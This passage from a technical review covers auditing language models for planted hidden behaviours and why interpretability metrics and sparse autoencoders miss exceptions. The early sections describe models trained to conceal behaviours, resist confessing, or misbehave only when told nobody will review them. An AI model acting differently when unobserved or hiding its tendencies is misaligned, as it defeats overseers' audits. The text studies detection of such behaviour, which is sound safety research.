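| Chat and "honesty" steering | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues plain text outside the chat format. In user sampling, it writes the user's message instead of the reply. In prefilling, the agent writes the first words of the model's reply. For the bulk versions, a helper model generated up to 100 varied prompts at a time. Without the helper, none of the three tools beat plain chat, partly because the agent seldom used them well. For example, the agent never tried text completion in two-thirds of the investigations where that tool was available.

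"Honesty" steering shifts the model's activations in a direction associated with honest answers. It made models output false admissions of faults, and the agent wasted time following them up.

Success rates varied widely between types of model, which the averages don't show. Bulk text completion succeeded more than 80% of the time on models trained on documents that explicitly described their behaviour. On the hardest type, models trained on demonstrations and penalised for confessing, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Those models are probably a better guide to exceptions that arise by accident, since a developer who doesn't know about an exception won't have written training documents that describe it.

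Finding evidence was also easier than interpreting it. One model was planted with a tendency to become more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. The other auditing agent's summaries described this directly, but Claude Haiku 4.5 mistook it for ordinary flattery. The GPT-4 agent made a similar mistake on the smooth numeric function, where it also had the evidence but drew the wrong conclusion.

AuditBench can measure missed behaviours better than false alarms. Every model has a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't show what the agent would report about a model without one. The models also have faults that nobody planted. A mistake in the training data taught some of them to write the user's next message after finishing their own. Sheshadri and colleagues found the problem only by scanning the agents' transcripts, then retrained the affected models and repeated their experiments.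 An agent that correctly reported this fault would have received no credit.

A planted behaviour can also be too weak for a fair test. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) tested seven AuditBench models built on a smaller base model, Qwen3-14B, selecting them by how clearly each one showed its planted behaviour.

### Are conditional behaviours harder to find?

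In a post about AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues report that ordinary chat reliably reveals behaviours that appear in nearly every response, such as flattery, but often fails to trigger those that depend on context. The closest thing to a controlled comparison is between the model that flatters everyone and the one that gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. Using only chat, the agent reliably identified the general flatterer but rarely the selective one.

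Some conditional behaviours are still easy to find. One model withholds information when a user might harm animals, and the agent identified its concern for animals in 60 of 64 investigations using only chat. The agent succeeded in only 17 of 64 on a model that defers to users when they are wrong. Conversations about a model's values may naturally turn to animals, but an investigator has little reason to make obvious mistakes and wait to be corrected. The difficulty seems to depend on how often the investigator's usual questions meet the condition, which is the mass of the exception under the investigator's distribution of prompts.

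Bulk user sampling was especially good at finding the selective flatterer. When the model wrote messages from imaginary users, some of those users said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then claimed to work for different employers and saw that the model's replies changed. With this tool, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 investigations of the document-trained model and 14 of 16 of the conversation-trained model, on the versions with weaker training against confession. None of the tools that read or altered the model's activations helped with this behaviour.

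The result for the conversation-trained model is surprising because Shenoy and colleagues suggest that models don't learn to name a trigger that appears only in users' messages. Sheshadri and colleagues also trained only on the assistant's side of each conversation, yet their model wrote messages as if from Anthropic employees. The assistant's replies may have mentioned Anthropic often enough for the model to learn the connection. Or a model may be able to reveal a condition when it imitates users even if it can't state it when asked.

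Kane and colleagues tested narrower conditions by training five models that misbehave only when the system prompt indicates that nobody will review the response. One, for example, normally warns users about obvious dangers but stops doing so under that prompt. For each model they also trained a control that never misbehaves. They tried ten standard ways of drawing out hidden behaviour, collecting 100 responses per model with each. The models with the planted behaviour showed it no more often than the controls did. An auditor who told the model that nobody was checking would have had a much better chance of finding the behaviour, but these methods gave no clue to try that prompt.

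They had more success with a method that doesn't require the condition. They trained each model on open examples of a suspected behaviour, letting only a small random fraction of the trainable weights change. When 5% of the weights could change, every model that already had the behaviour under its narrow condition was faster than its control at learning to show it in general. When all the weights could change, this difference tended to disappear, because a model without the behaviour could learn it just as easily.

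The method also worked on a behaviour that nobody had planted. An earlier search over many prompts had found some that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code when it hadn't, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the weights, training on false claims about code produced 64% of the effect of full training, while training on either of the other behaviours produced none.

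Kane and colleagues have not compared their method with others in a realistic audit. Their method also requires the auditor to suspect a particular behaviour in advance, and a positive result does not show when that behaviour occurs. This would be like learning that the capital function sometimes returns "undefined" for a country, without learning that those countries are in South America.

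## Why can a description that leaves out an exception score well?

Most scores for descriptions are averages, so a small exception has little effect on them. If two descriptions differ only on an exception region of mass m, their accuracy can differ by at most m. For the capital function, leaving out South America lowers accuracy by about 6 percentage points.

A description that leaves out an exception can even score higher on average than one that describes the exception imperfectly. Suppose an explainer sees the function fail for Peru and Brazil, and writes that it returns the capital "but 'undefined' in the Americas". The function returns a capital for 23 of the 35 countries in the Americas, so this description is right for 172 of 195 countries, or 88%. The plain rule that the function returns the capital scores 94%. A new exception clause raises accuracy only if the plain rule fails on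 more than half of the inputs the clause covers. An explainer that always kept the higher-scoring description would discard a partly correct discovery.

### A missing interval that still passes

FIND's numeric functions show how lenient a pass mark can be. The explainer writes code that imitates the function, and Schwettmann and colleagues compute a normalised squared error,

E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / E[f(x)²]

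where f is the real function, g is the explainer's code, and E is the average over inputs from −128 to 128. An error below 0.1 counts as a success. They don't work out how much a missed interval adds to this error, but the formula makes it easy to calculate for a simple case.

The function f(x) = |x| makes negative numbers positive and averages 64 over this range. Suppose its outputs are corrupted for inputs from −10 to 10, an interval of length 20, which is the maximum for FIND's finite intervals. The random values there are close enough to the average to treat as exactly 64. An explainer that misses the interval writes g(x) = |x|.

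1. Outside the interval, the code is exactly right and the squared error is zero.
2. Inside it, the squared error is (64 − |x|)². This is 4,096 at zero and 2,916 at either end, with an average of about 3,489.
3. The interval is 20/256 of the range, so the average squared error over the whole range is 3,489 × 20/256, or about 273.
4. The average of f(x)² over the whole range is about 5,779.
5. The normalised error is 273/5,779, or about 0.047.

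The code passes because its measured error is less than half the permitted amount, even though it is wrong by at least 54 everywhere in the corrupted interval. A corrupted interval centred on zero would have to be about 93 long, more than a third of the range, for the code to fail.

A description can also pass on the same score when it includes an exception that doesn't exist. The GPT-4 agent's code for the smooth function wrongly treats the interval between −6 and 0 as an exception, but its normalised error is about 0.041, so it passes.

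Leaving out an exception can also produce a large squared error, because a single miss can be arbitrarily large. If the function returned 1,000 instead of 64 on the interval from −10 to 10, the error would be about 0.93. FIND keeps its random values near the average, which also keeps the misses moderate.

### Multiple-choice questions

For factual functions, a judge model uses the description to answer FIND's ten multiple-choice questions. Each question has one correct input-output pair and two wrong pairs, such as "ruby → red", that come from other functions. If the function has an exception, two of the ten correct pairs come from the region where the exception applies, such as "Peru → undefined".

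A judge that reads "maps countries to capitals" should get the eight questions that don't test the exception right. On a question about Peru, the correct pair doesn't fit the description, which predicts Lima. But if the alternatives are about gemstones and rivers, they fit even worse, and the judge can pick Peru by elimination. If elimination works on both questions that do test the exception, the description scores 10 out of 10, the same as one that states the exception. Even if the judge guesses at random on those two questions, the expected score is 8.7.

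A better judge wouldn't solve this. When Schwettmann and colleagues gave people the same task, GPT-4's descriptions of factual functions scored 0.70 on average, compared with 0.72 when the judge model did it. They suggest adding more questions from the exception region, but a judge could answer many of those by elimination too. A more reliable fix is to include the plain rule's prediction among the wrong answers. If the choices include both "Peru → Lima" and "Peru → undefined", a judge that follows the plain description will choose Lima and get the question wrong.

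### Which metrics fall when a description is too broad?

Researchers score descriptions of neurons and latents in many other ways. Oikarinen and colleagues compared 18 metrics in a framework they call NeuronEval, which reduces each evaluation to two lists. One list records how strongly the neuron or latent responds to each input, and the other records whether the description covers that input. Each metric is a formula for comparing the two lists.

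Each metric underwent two tests, both starting from the correct description of a unit. The missing labels test removes a random half of the inputs that the description covers, making the description too narrow. The extra labels test adds random inputs until the description covers twice as many, making it too broad. The score should fall in both tests. A metric passes if its score falls by more than 0.001 for over 90% of units, both in real networks and in simulations of ideal units.

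An omitted exception is a case of extra labels, because the description covers inputs on which the unit is silent. The results on real networks for seven of the metrics were:

| Metric | Score fell with missing labels | Score fell with extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% of units | 0% of units |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
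| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Correlation, top-and-random sample | 87.8% | 60.3% |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. AUC is the probability that the description ranks a random active input above a random silent one, counting ties as half. Only five of the 18 metrics, including F1 and ordinary correlation, passed both tests.

Broadening a description never lowers its recall, and one of the most common human evaluations measures recall. Researchers show people the inputs that activate a unit most strongly and ask whether the description fits them. "Active on country names" would look perfect for the latent that doesn't activate on South American countries, and showing people more active inputs wouldn't change that.

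Accuracy and AUC fail for a different reason. Almost all of the score comes from inputs where the unit is inactive and the description correctly predicts this. If a unit is active on one input in 10,000, a description that covers twice as many inputs as it should loses only 0.0001 in accuracy. This is a serious problem for latents, which are trained to be active rarely.

Real exceptions are not random sets of inputs, so random extra labels may not be a good model of them. Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the test on an image classifier, replacing the random labels with a real, broader category, such as "animal" for a unit that responds only to dogs. The five passing metrics still fell for more than 99% of units, and recall still didn't fall for any.

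### How top-and-random sampling hides exceptions

Correlation detects extra labels for 99.9% of units when the inputs are sampled uniformly, but for only 60.3% with top-and-random sampling, where half of the inputs activate the unit strongly and the other half are random. Researchers use top-and-random sampling because labelling is expensive and a small random sample might contain no inputs that activate a rare unit.

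The top half of the sample can't reveal an omitted exception. The unit is active on all of those inputs, while an exception of this kind consists of inputs on which it is silent. That leaves the random half, which in these experiments had 25 inputs. If the description wrongly covers a share q of all inputs, the chance that at least one of them is in the sample is

1 − (1 − q)²⁵

This formula closely matches what Oikarinen and colleagues found in their simulations of ideal units, where the extra labels were as common as the unit's active inputs:

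| Share of inputs wrongly covered | Chance from the formula | Score fell in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92.8% | 92.8% |
| 1% | 22.2% | 22.6% |
| 0.1% | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| 0.01% | 0.25% | 0.1% |

A small exception to a rare concept will almost never appear in a small random sample. Suppose a latent activates on the names of countries outside South America, which make up one word in 1,000, and every country is mentioned equally often. South American countries then make up about one word in 15,000, so only about one in 600 evaluations that use 25 random words would include one.

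Oikarinen and colleagues note that oversampling active inputs is acceptable if the calculation corrects for it by weighting each input properly. This removes the bias on average, but no weighting can recover an exception missing from the sample. It is better to choose inputs where the concept is likely to be present, whether or not the unit responds. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) does this for images, using estimates from SigLIP, a model that matches images with text, to decide which images people should label. In its tests, this method estimated the full-dataset correlation much better than other sampling methods did.

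*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds "harder negatives" to its test sets. These are inputs that activate a similar latent but not the one being described. If a second latent responded to South American countries, those names could appear in the test and lower the score of the description "country names".

Some test sets allow high scores without any description. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined the top-and-random data that OpenAI published with its descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons. Each neuron's file lists its five most activating passages first. Predicting activity on every word of those five passages, and none elsewhere, gives an average correlation of 0.227 with the real activations. GPT-4's predictions from the descriptions reached 0.160. GPT-4 didn't see the order of the passages, so it couldn't have used this shortcut. But the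 result shows how much of the score depends on telling strongly activating passages from ordinary ones, and a description of the general topic is often enough for that.

In another popular test, a language model judges whether marked words in a passage match the description. In the stored data for 500 latents on Neuronpedia, a website that publishes such descriptions, most positive passages had the strongest activation exactly in the middle. Answering "yes" whenever the middle token was marked gave a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the descriptions. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on positive and negative examples. Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the site's code, so the exact figure is somewhat uncertain.

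Chen advises reporting each description's score alongside the best score such a shortcut can reach, and checking that the score drops sharply when descriptions are shuffled between latents. In one test with the position cue removed, a commercial model's average correlation was 0.331 when it used the real descriptions and 0.013 when it used shuffled ones. This shows that the descriptions contributed something, but "country names" would also easily beat a shuffled description, whether or not it mentioned the exception.

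### Small exceptions and good metrics

Choosing a metric that passes both of the NeuronEval tests solves only part of the problem, because the extra labels test makes a description twice as broad as it should be. Most exceptions are much smaller. If an exception covers 5% of a concept and the description is otherwise perfect, its precision is 0.95 and its recall is 1, so

F1 = 2 × 0.95 × 1 / (0.95 + 1) = 0.974

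The earlier example of 1,000 words, 195 of them country names, gives similar results. The description "active on country names" gets these scores:

| Metric | Score |
|---|---|
| Recall | 1.000 |
| AUC | 0.993 |
| Accuracy | 0.988 |
| F1 | 0.968 |
| Correlation | 0.962 |
| Precision | 0.938 |

Oikarinen and colleagues also ran a milder version of their test that adds a third more labels instead of doubling them, and F1 and correlation still fell for over 99% of units. Both scores would also fall for the country latent, since 0.968 is more than 0.001 below a perfect score. But the test compares each score with that of a description known to be correct, and someone studying a real unit has no such description. They would see only the 0.968, which is far higher than the scores of most real descriptions, so they would have little reason to look for an exception.

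A loss of 0.03 is also small compared with the effects of other factors on these scores. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) found that choices in the scoring procedure account for more of the variation in latents' scores than the autoencoders do. A researcher who saw a description's score drop from 0.97 to 0.94 on a new set of texts could reasonably attribute the drop to the texts.

### High scores alongside frequent failures

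In the best-known early case, descriptions scored well despite missing far more than a 5% exception. In 2023, OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL and scored each description by correlation on ten passages, five top-activating and five random. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) examined a random 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8.

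To measure each description's precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted the description and put each one in a sentence, then checked whether the neuron was active. To measure recall, they searched a large body of text for passages that activated the neuron and checked whether the description covered them. Average precision was 0.64, so the neurons were inactive on about a third of the phrases that fitted their descriptions. Average recall was 0.50, so the descriptions did not cover half of the text that activated the neurons.

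One neuron with the description "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday" in the examples. Another, described as responding to colour words, was active on "violet" and "pink" but not on "magenta". Each word appeared in only one sentence, which isn't enough to tell whether these are exceptions or noise.

Among the 300 descriptions, F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with OpenAI's original scores. This comparison is a little unfair to the original scores, which were all between 0.8 and 1, because a narrow range weakens any correlation. Still, within that range, a higher score did not indicate a more accurate description.

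Huang and colleagues explain the gap with a neuron that is active only on "2000" but is described as "the years 2000 and 2001". The description's precision is 50% if a test includes both years equally often. On OpenAI's test, the five top passages all contain "2000", so the error can appear only if at least one of the five random passages contains "2001". If one passage in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance of this is about 0.5%. If none of the random passages contains it, the description can get a perfect score.

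GPT-2 XL dates from 2019, and most researchers have since moved from neurons to latents, but some high-scoring latents still often fail to activate on passages similar to those that activate them. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) studied latents from Google's Gemma 2 2B. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 passages that activated a latent, asked for ten similar ones without using any description, and counted how many of the ten activated the latent. Of 1,347 latents with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 activated on half of the new passages or fewer, including 23 that activated on a fifth or fewer.

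Poor imitations don't seem to explain this. Human raters, who didn't know which passages were which, judged 79% of the failed imitations indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of real activating passages. Chance could account for some of the 82, because a latent that responds to 70% of similar text would still respond to five or fewer out of ten about 15% of the time. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the 23.

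### The case for short descriptions

There are good reasons to leave exceptions out. Someone searching millions of latents for those related to countries needs labels they can read at a glance. Trying to account for every failure can also make a description worse, as it did for FOLD-R on the census data.

Explainers often leave out exceptions because researchers ask for brevity. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* prompts its explainer for one or two sentences on "the common pattern across all examples", using examples that strongly activate the latent. An explainer can follow these instructions by answering "country names" without mentioning any exceptions.

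A description can be short as long as it states its scope. "Returns the capital" reads as a claim about every country. "Returned the capital for all 20 countries tested, none in South America" is also short, but it is true, and the next tester can see from it that South American countries are a good place to start. FIND's prompts ask for the simple description and any exception under separate headings, so a reader who wants only the general idea can skip the exception.

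Vague wording leaves a description's scope unclear. Huang and colleagues give the example "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which doesn't specify whether the neuron should respond to a question mark. More than 30% of OpenAI's descriptions contained the phrase "related to". Such descriptions are hard to refute, because whenever the neuron doesn't respond, a defender can say that the input was outside the scope. Huang and colleagues suggest using a programming language or another formal notation instead. That would settle the scope but lose some of the readability that makes short descriptions attractive.

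How much an omitted exception matters depends on what the description is for. Tian and colleagues discuss a latent that appears to respond to harmful requests. A researcher collecting examples of harmful requests can use it even if it misses some kinds, but a company blocking them needs to know which kinds it misses before relying on it, since a user could get past the filter with one of those.

### Reporting the worst group as well as the average

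In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue that how an evaluation combines its results is a choice that needs justifying. They studied explanations of individual decisions, such as which facts about an applicant led a model to refuse a loan. Of the eight criteria they analysed, seven take an average and one uses a correlation. Their framework would also allow a criterion to take the lowest result, but none of the eight does. The same choice arises when scoring descriptions of functions and units, and averaging is a poor method for finding exceptions.

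The strictest alternative is to report the worst result on any single input, as some researchers do for circuits. This gives the plain rule for the capital function a score of zero. But it gives the same score to a rule that fails once because of a typo in the answer key, so it can't distinguish exceptions from noise.

Reporting results by group makes an exception obvious only if the groups resemble the exception. If a tester splits countries by continent, the plain rule scores 0% in South America and 100% everywhere else. If the tester treats the Americas as one group, the lowest score is 66%. If the tester groups countries by first letter, the lowest score is 75%, for V, because the rule fails for Venezuela but holds for Vanuatu, Vatican City and Vietnam. Someone who saw that result would have little reason to suspect an exception for South America.

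A small group can also score low by chance. The faulty version of the capital function fails on a random 6% of calls. If a tester divides 200 calls into 20 groups of ten, there is a 92% chance that at least one group will score 80% or lower. The tester can check whether a low score was due to chance by running new inputs from the worst group. With the faulty function, the group's score should rise to about 94%, while with the original function, South America would stay at zero.

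## Why do sparse autoencoder latents skip inputs they should respond to?

A latent can follow a simple rule on nearly every input, such as activating on words that start with S, but stay inactive on a few words that fit the rule. One common cause is the sparse autoencoder's training, which can give a latent an exception even if the language model under study has none.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

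At each layer, a language model represents a token as a long list of numbers, a. Researchers usually assume that a is roughly a sum of directions, one for each concept present, such as "starts with S". A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these directions in two steps:

f = ReLU(W_enc a + b_enc)

â = W_dec f + b_dec

The encoder has one direction for each latent (a row of the matrix W_enc), and a latent's activation is larger the further the vector a points in that direction. ReLU sets negative values to zero, which makes the latent inactive. The decoder has a second direction for each latent (a column of W_dec). It multiplies each decoder direction by the latent's activation and adds the results to get â, the reconstruction of a. The b terms are constant offsets. A latent's encoder direction therefore determines when it is active, while its decoder direction, which need not match, determines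 what it contributes to the reconstruction.

Training minimises

‖a − â‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty on the total activation of the latents, and λ sets its weight. Some designs replace the penalty with a limit on how many latents can be active, for each token (TopK) or on average over a batch of tokens (BatchTopK).

### Why absorption lowers the loss

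The word "short" always starts with S, so whenever the direction for "short" is present, the direction for "starts with S" should be too. Chanin and colleagues showed that this dependence is enough to produce an exception, through a process they call feature absorption. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and w the direction for the word "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. The activations are s + w for "short" and, ignoring everything else, s for other words that start with S.

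1. In the solution a researcher would want, latent 1 has s as both its encoder and decoder direction, and latent 2 has w as both. On "short", each has an activation of 1. The reconstruction is s + w, which is exactly right, and the penalty is 2λ.
2. Now change latent 2's decoder direction to s + w. Latent 2 can reconstruct "short" by itself.
3. Latent 1 must then be silent on "short", or the reconstruction would include s twice. Changing its encoder direction to s − w achieves this. Its activation is still 1 on other S words, but on "short" it is 1 − 1 = 0.
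4. The reconstruction is still perfect on every word, and the penalty on "short" has fallen from 2λ to λ.

Training adjusts weights gradually, so it also matters whether each small step towards absorption helps. Chanin and colleagues prove that it does. They give latent 1 the encoder direction s − δw and latent 2 the decoder direction w + δs, where δ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). On "short", latent 1's activation is 1 − δ and latent 2's is 1, so the reconstruction is

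(1 − δ)s + (w + δs) = s + w

for every δ. If p is the probability of "short" and q is the probability of any other S word, the average total activation is

p(2 − δ) + q

which falls steadily as δ rises. The reconstruction error stays at zero, so the loss falls too, provided that "short" ever occurs.

The proof covers only this one family of weights, so it doesn't show that absorption is the best possible solution. It also allows latent 2's decoder direction to grow longer. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, describes standard training as keeping all decoder directions the same length. With that constraint, latent 2 needs an activation of √2, or about 1.41, to reconstruct "short" alone. This is less than 2, so absorption still lowers the loss.

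Training puts similar pressure on designs without a sparsity penalty. If one latent can represent what would otherwise take two, the autoencoder can use the freed slot for something else and reconstruct the activations better.

### A toy experiment with four features

Chanin and colleagues tested this on artificial data with four features, each a direction in 50-dimensional space. Feature 0 was present in 25% of inputs, and features 1, 2 and 3 in 5% each. They trained an autoencoder with four latents on 100 million inputs. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder learned one latent per feature and reproduced all four directions perfectly.

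They then let feature 1 occur only when feature 0 was also present, without changing how often feature 1 occurred. The latent for feature 0 stopped activating whenever feature 1 was present, and the decoder direction of feature 1's latent became a mixture of both features. The latents for features 2 and 3 were as good as before. Feature 1 is present in a fifth of the cases where feature 0 is, so the description "active when feature 0 is present" would have a precision of 80%.

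Less tidy data produced only partial absorption, so a latent's exception can be a matter of degree. When the strength of feature 0 varied a little, its latent still activated at 0.22 on inputs that contained both features at full strength, compared with 1.00 when feature 0 appeared alone. If feature 0's strength dropped to 0.75, the latent did not activate. In another test, feature 1 appeared without feature 0 in 5% of cases, and feature 0's latent activated at 0.67 when both were present.

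A general latent can also replace specific ones. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, call this absorption too. They consider a family such as fruits, with k members present at once, where each member's direction is a shared parent direction plus α times a direction of its own. Their penalty is λ for each active latent. One latent per member gives a perfect reconstruction at a cost of λk. A single parent latent costs only λ but leaves an error of α²k, so it is cheaper when

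λ ≥ α²k / (k − 1)

In simulations, this formula was accurate to within 15% in all 30 settings tested. But it can't explain why a latent skips "short". A token contains only one word, so k is 1, and a parent latent alone would save nothing and add an error.

### The word "short" in a real autoencoder

Chanin and colleagues found a clear case of absorption in an autoencoder for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. The autoencoder has about 16,000 latents, of which an average of 59 are active on each token. Latent 6510 looks like a detector for words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It is active on most of these words but not on "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants such as "short" and "SHORT", is active instead.

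This could be a coincidence, since a latent for the word "short" should be active on "short" anyway. To demonstrate absorption, Chanin and colleagues had to show that latent 1085 also carries first-letter information. They trained a linear probe, which predicts the first letter from a weighted sum of the model's activations. The probe's weights give a direction for "starts with S". Latent 1085's decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with that direction (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). That is about a fifth of latent 6510's similarity, but latent 1085's activation is about five times as large, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

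They then ran two ablations, experiments that remove part of a network's computation to see what changes. They gave the model examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and asked it for the first letter of "short". They measured the model's raw score for S minus its average raw score for the other letters.

In the first ablation, they set each latent to zero in turn. They kept the part of the activations that the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct, so nothing else at that layer changed. Removing latent 1085 lowered the measure by more than 6, while removing any other latent changed it by well under 0.5. The drop must therefore have come from latent 1085. A correlation between the latent and the correct answer couldn't have shown this, since the model might not have been using the latent's output at all.

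The first ablation doesn't show which part of latent 1085's output mattered. The output also identifies the word, and later layers might compute the first letter from that. In the second ablation, Chanin and colleagues ablated all of latent 1085's contribution except its component along the "starts with S" direction. This had no significant effect, so the model must have relied on that direction.

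Absorption may also explain why editing a model through its latents works unevenly. Chanin and colleagues tried to change the letter the model reported for a word by switching off the latent for the true letter and switching on another letter's latent. The model's answer changed completely for some words and not at all for others. Switching off latent 6510 can't affect "short", because the latent is already off for that word.

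### Detecting absorption

Reconstruction scores do little to reveal absorption, because absorption leaves the reconstruction intact. More generally, *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* points out that a reconstruction score can be 0.99 even when 5% of latents behave incorrectly.

A tester needs to know when a latent should be active. A word's spelling shows whether it starts with S, but not whether the model represents this at a given layer. If a probe correctly classifies "short" from the activations at that layer, the information is there, and a "starts with S" latent that is inactive has missed it.

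Chanin and colleagues' original metric has four steps:

1. Find the main latents for each letter. Sometimes there are several, as in an autoencoder with one latent for words starting with a lower-case "l" and another for a capital "L". This is not absorption, so the metric treats them as a group. It adds latents to the group for as long as each addition raises the group's F1 by more than 0.03.
2. Find words that the probe classifies correctly but on which all the main latents are silent.
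3. Estimate the effect of ablating each of the other latents on the model's answer.
4. Count the word as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect leads the next by at least 1.0 and has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number that the probe classifies correctly. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds for Gemma 2 2B and some for two other small models. The rate was higher in autoencoders with more latents and in those with fewer latents active at once.

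"A is for Absorption" acknowledges that its metric probably underestimates absorption. The metric leaves out partial absorption and cases where several latents together absorb a feature. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers. By then the model has copied the first letter to the position where it outputs its answer, so ablating latents at the original word has little effect.

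Karvonen and colleagues designed their metric to cover these cases. It measures how much of the probe's direction each latent adds to the reconstruction of a word. If M is the total from the main latents and A is the total from the others, the word's score is

A / (A + M)

The score is zero if the main latents account for all of the probe's direction in the model's activations. The final figure is the average score over all words the probe classifies correctly. In the toy example of partial absorption, M is 0.22 and A is about 0.78, so the score is 0.78. The original metric would record no absorption in this example because the main latent is still slightly active.

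| | Chanin and colleagues | Karvonen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that other latents took over | Ablation changes the model's answer | Other latents add the probe's direction |
| Main latent weakly active | Not counted | Counted in proportion |
| Several latents share the work | Mostly missed | Counted |
| Usable layers of Gemma 2 2B | Up to 17 | All |

Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, consider the newer metric more consistent across layers. But without an ablation, the metric can't show that the model uses the information in the absorbing latents. It may also overestimate absorption, because the published settings effectively disable its thresholds for ignoring latents that contribute little. Any other latent that points even slightly in the probe's direction can then count, even if the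 overlap is accidental.

Both metrics also require the tester to know the concept beforehand. A program can label the whole vocabulary by first letter, but nobody has such labels for most of what a language model represents. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that tests of this kind examine only a fraction of an autoencoder's latents. Neither metric can detect a latent's exceptions for a concept that nobody has labeled.

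Comparing each latent's encoder and decoder directions might reveal absorption without labels. In the "short" example, latent 1's encoder direction is s − w after full absorption, while its decoder direction is still s, so their cosine similarity falls from 1 to 0.71. Chanin and colleagues suggest this approach but note that the two directions can differ for other reasons.

### Attempts to reduce absorption

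The simplest remedies are to use fewer latents or to let more be active at once, but Chanin and colleagues found that neither was sufficient. Letting more latents be active tends to make them harder for people to interpret, according to Karvonen and colleagues. Using fewer latents causes a different problem, which *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) calls hedging. If an autoencoder has too few latents to give each of two related concepts its own latent, it mixes part of one concept into the other's latent, because this lowers the reconstruction error.

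Matryoshka autoencoders change the loss instead. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) trained one with 65,536 latents to reconstruct the activations five times, using only the first 2,048 latents, then the first 6,144, and so on up to the full set. The loss adds up all five errors. Suppose the "starts with S" latent is among the first 2,048 and the "short" latent is not. The smallest reconstruction can't use the "short" latent, so if the "starts with S" latent didn't activate on the word "short", that reconstruction would lack the first letter and its error would rise. This protection is weaker if both latents are in the first group, because the "short" latent is then available in every reconstruction and can represent the first letter itself.

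On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with an average of 40 active latents per token, Bussmann and colleagues compared this design with an ordinary BatchTopK autoencoder:

| | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Main latents per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance in activations explained | 70% | 72% |

Training took about 50% longer. Bussmann and colleagues conclude that absorption comes from a short-sighted training objective and isn't a fundamental limit of sparse autoencoders.

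Karvonen and colleagues' comparison of more than 200 autoencoders spanning seven designs largely supports them. As the number of latents grew from about 4,000 to 65,000, absorption worsened in every design, but only slightly in the Matryoshka design. With more than 200 latents active per token, however, the Matryoshka design was often no better than the others across the benchmark.

In the same comparison, larger autoencoders generally had higher automated interpretability scores, which measure how well a language model can use a latent's description to predict when the latent is active. A researcher who chose an autoencoder by that score would tend to choose one with more absorption, so this is another example of a description's score hiding exceptions.

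The smallest group of latents in the Matryoshka design works like a very small autoencoder, so it is prone to hedging. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso point out that absorption subtracts the specific concept from the general latent's encoder direction, while hedging adds it. They therefore gave the smaller reconstructions less weight in the loss, so that the two effects would partly cancel. In a toy model with one general feature and three specific ones, a weight of 0.25 on the smaller reconstruction gave nearly perfect latents.

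On Gemma 2 2B, they gave each reconstruction 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one. This weighting beat both the ordinary and the standard Matryoshka designs on several tests of how well latents match concepts, and still did well on absorption. They don't expect it to solve either problem completely, because different concepts can need different weights.

In *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Martin-Linares and Ling (2026) tried to find a small set of reliable latents that new autoencoders could reuse. They trained a Matryoshka autoencoder, kept the latents in its smallest group that mattered most to the model's predictions, and restarted training with those latents' encoder directions fixed. Seven rounds, each on 500 million tokens, left a core of 197 latents. New autoencoders built around this core had better absorption scores than the standard Matryoshka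 design. Once the core is found, reusing it takes no more compute than training an ordinary Matryoshka autoencoder. Automated interpretability scores dropped sharply when the fewest latents were active.

Retraining an autoencoder on a modified network doesn't seem to be enough to reduce absorption. Gupte and colleagues removed half the weights in Gemma 2 2B's main components and trained a new autoencoder on the pruned model. Its absorption scores were similar to those of the autoencoder trained on the original model.

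### Does the exception belong to the network?

In the toy experiment, the experimenters had put feature 0 in every input where its latent failed to activate, so the exception clearly existed only in the autoencoder.

The probe found the first letter of "short" in the model's activations, and the ablations showed that the model used it. "Active on words that start with S, except 'short'" is a good description of latent 6510, but Gemma itself does recognise that "short" starts with S.

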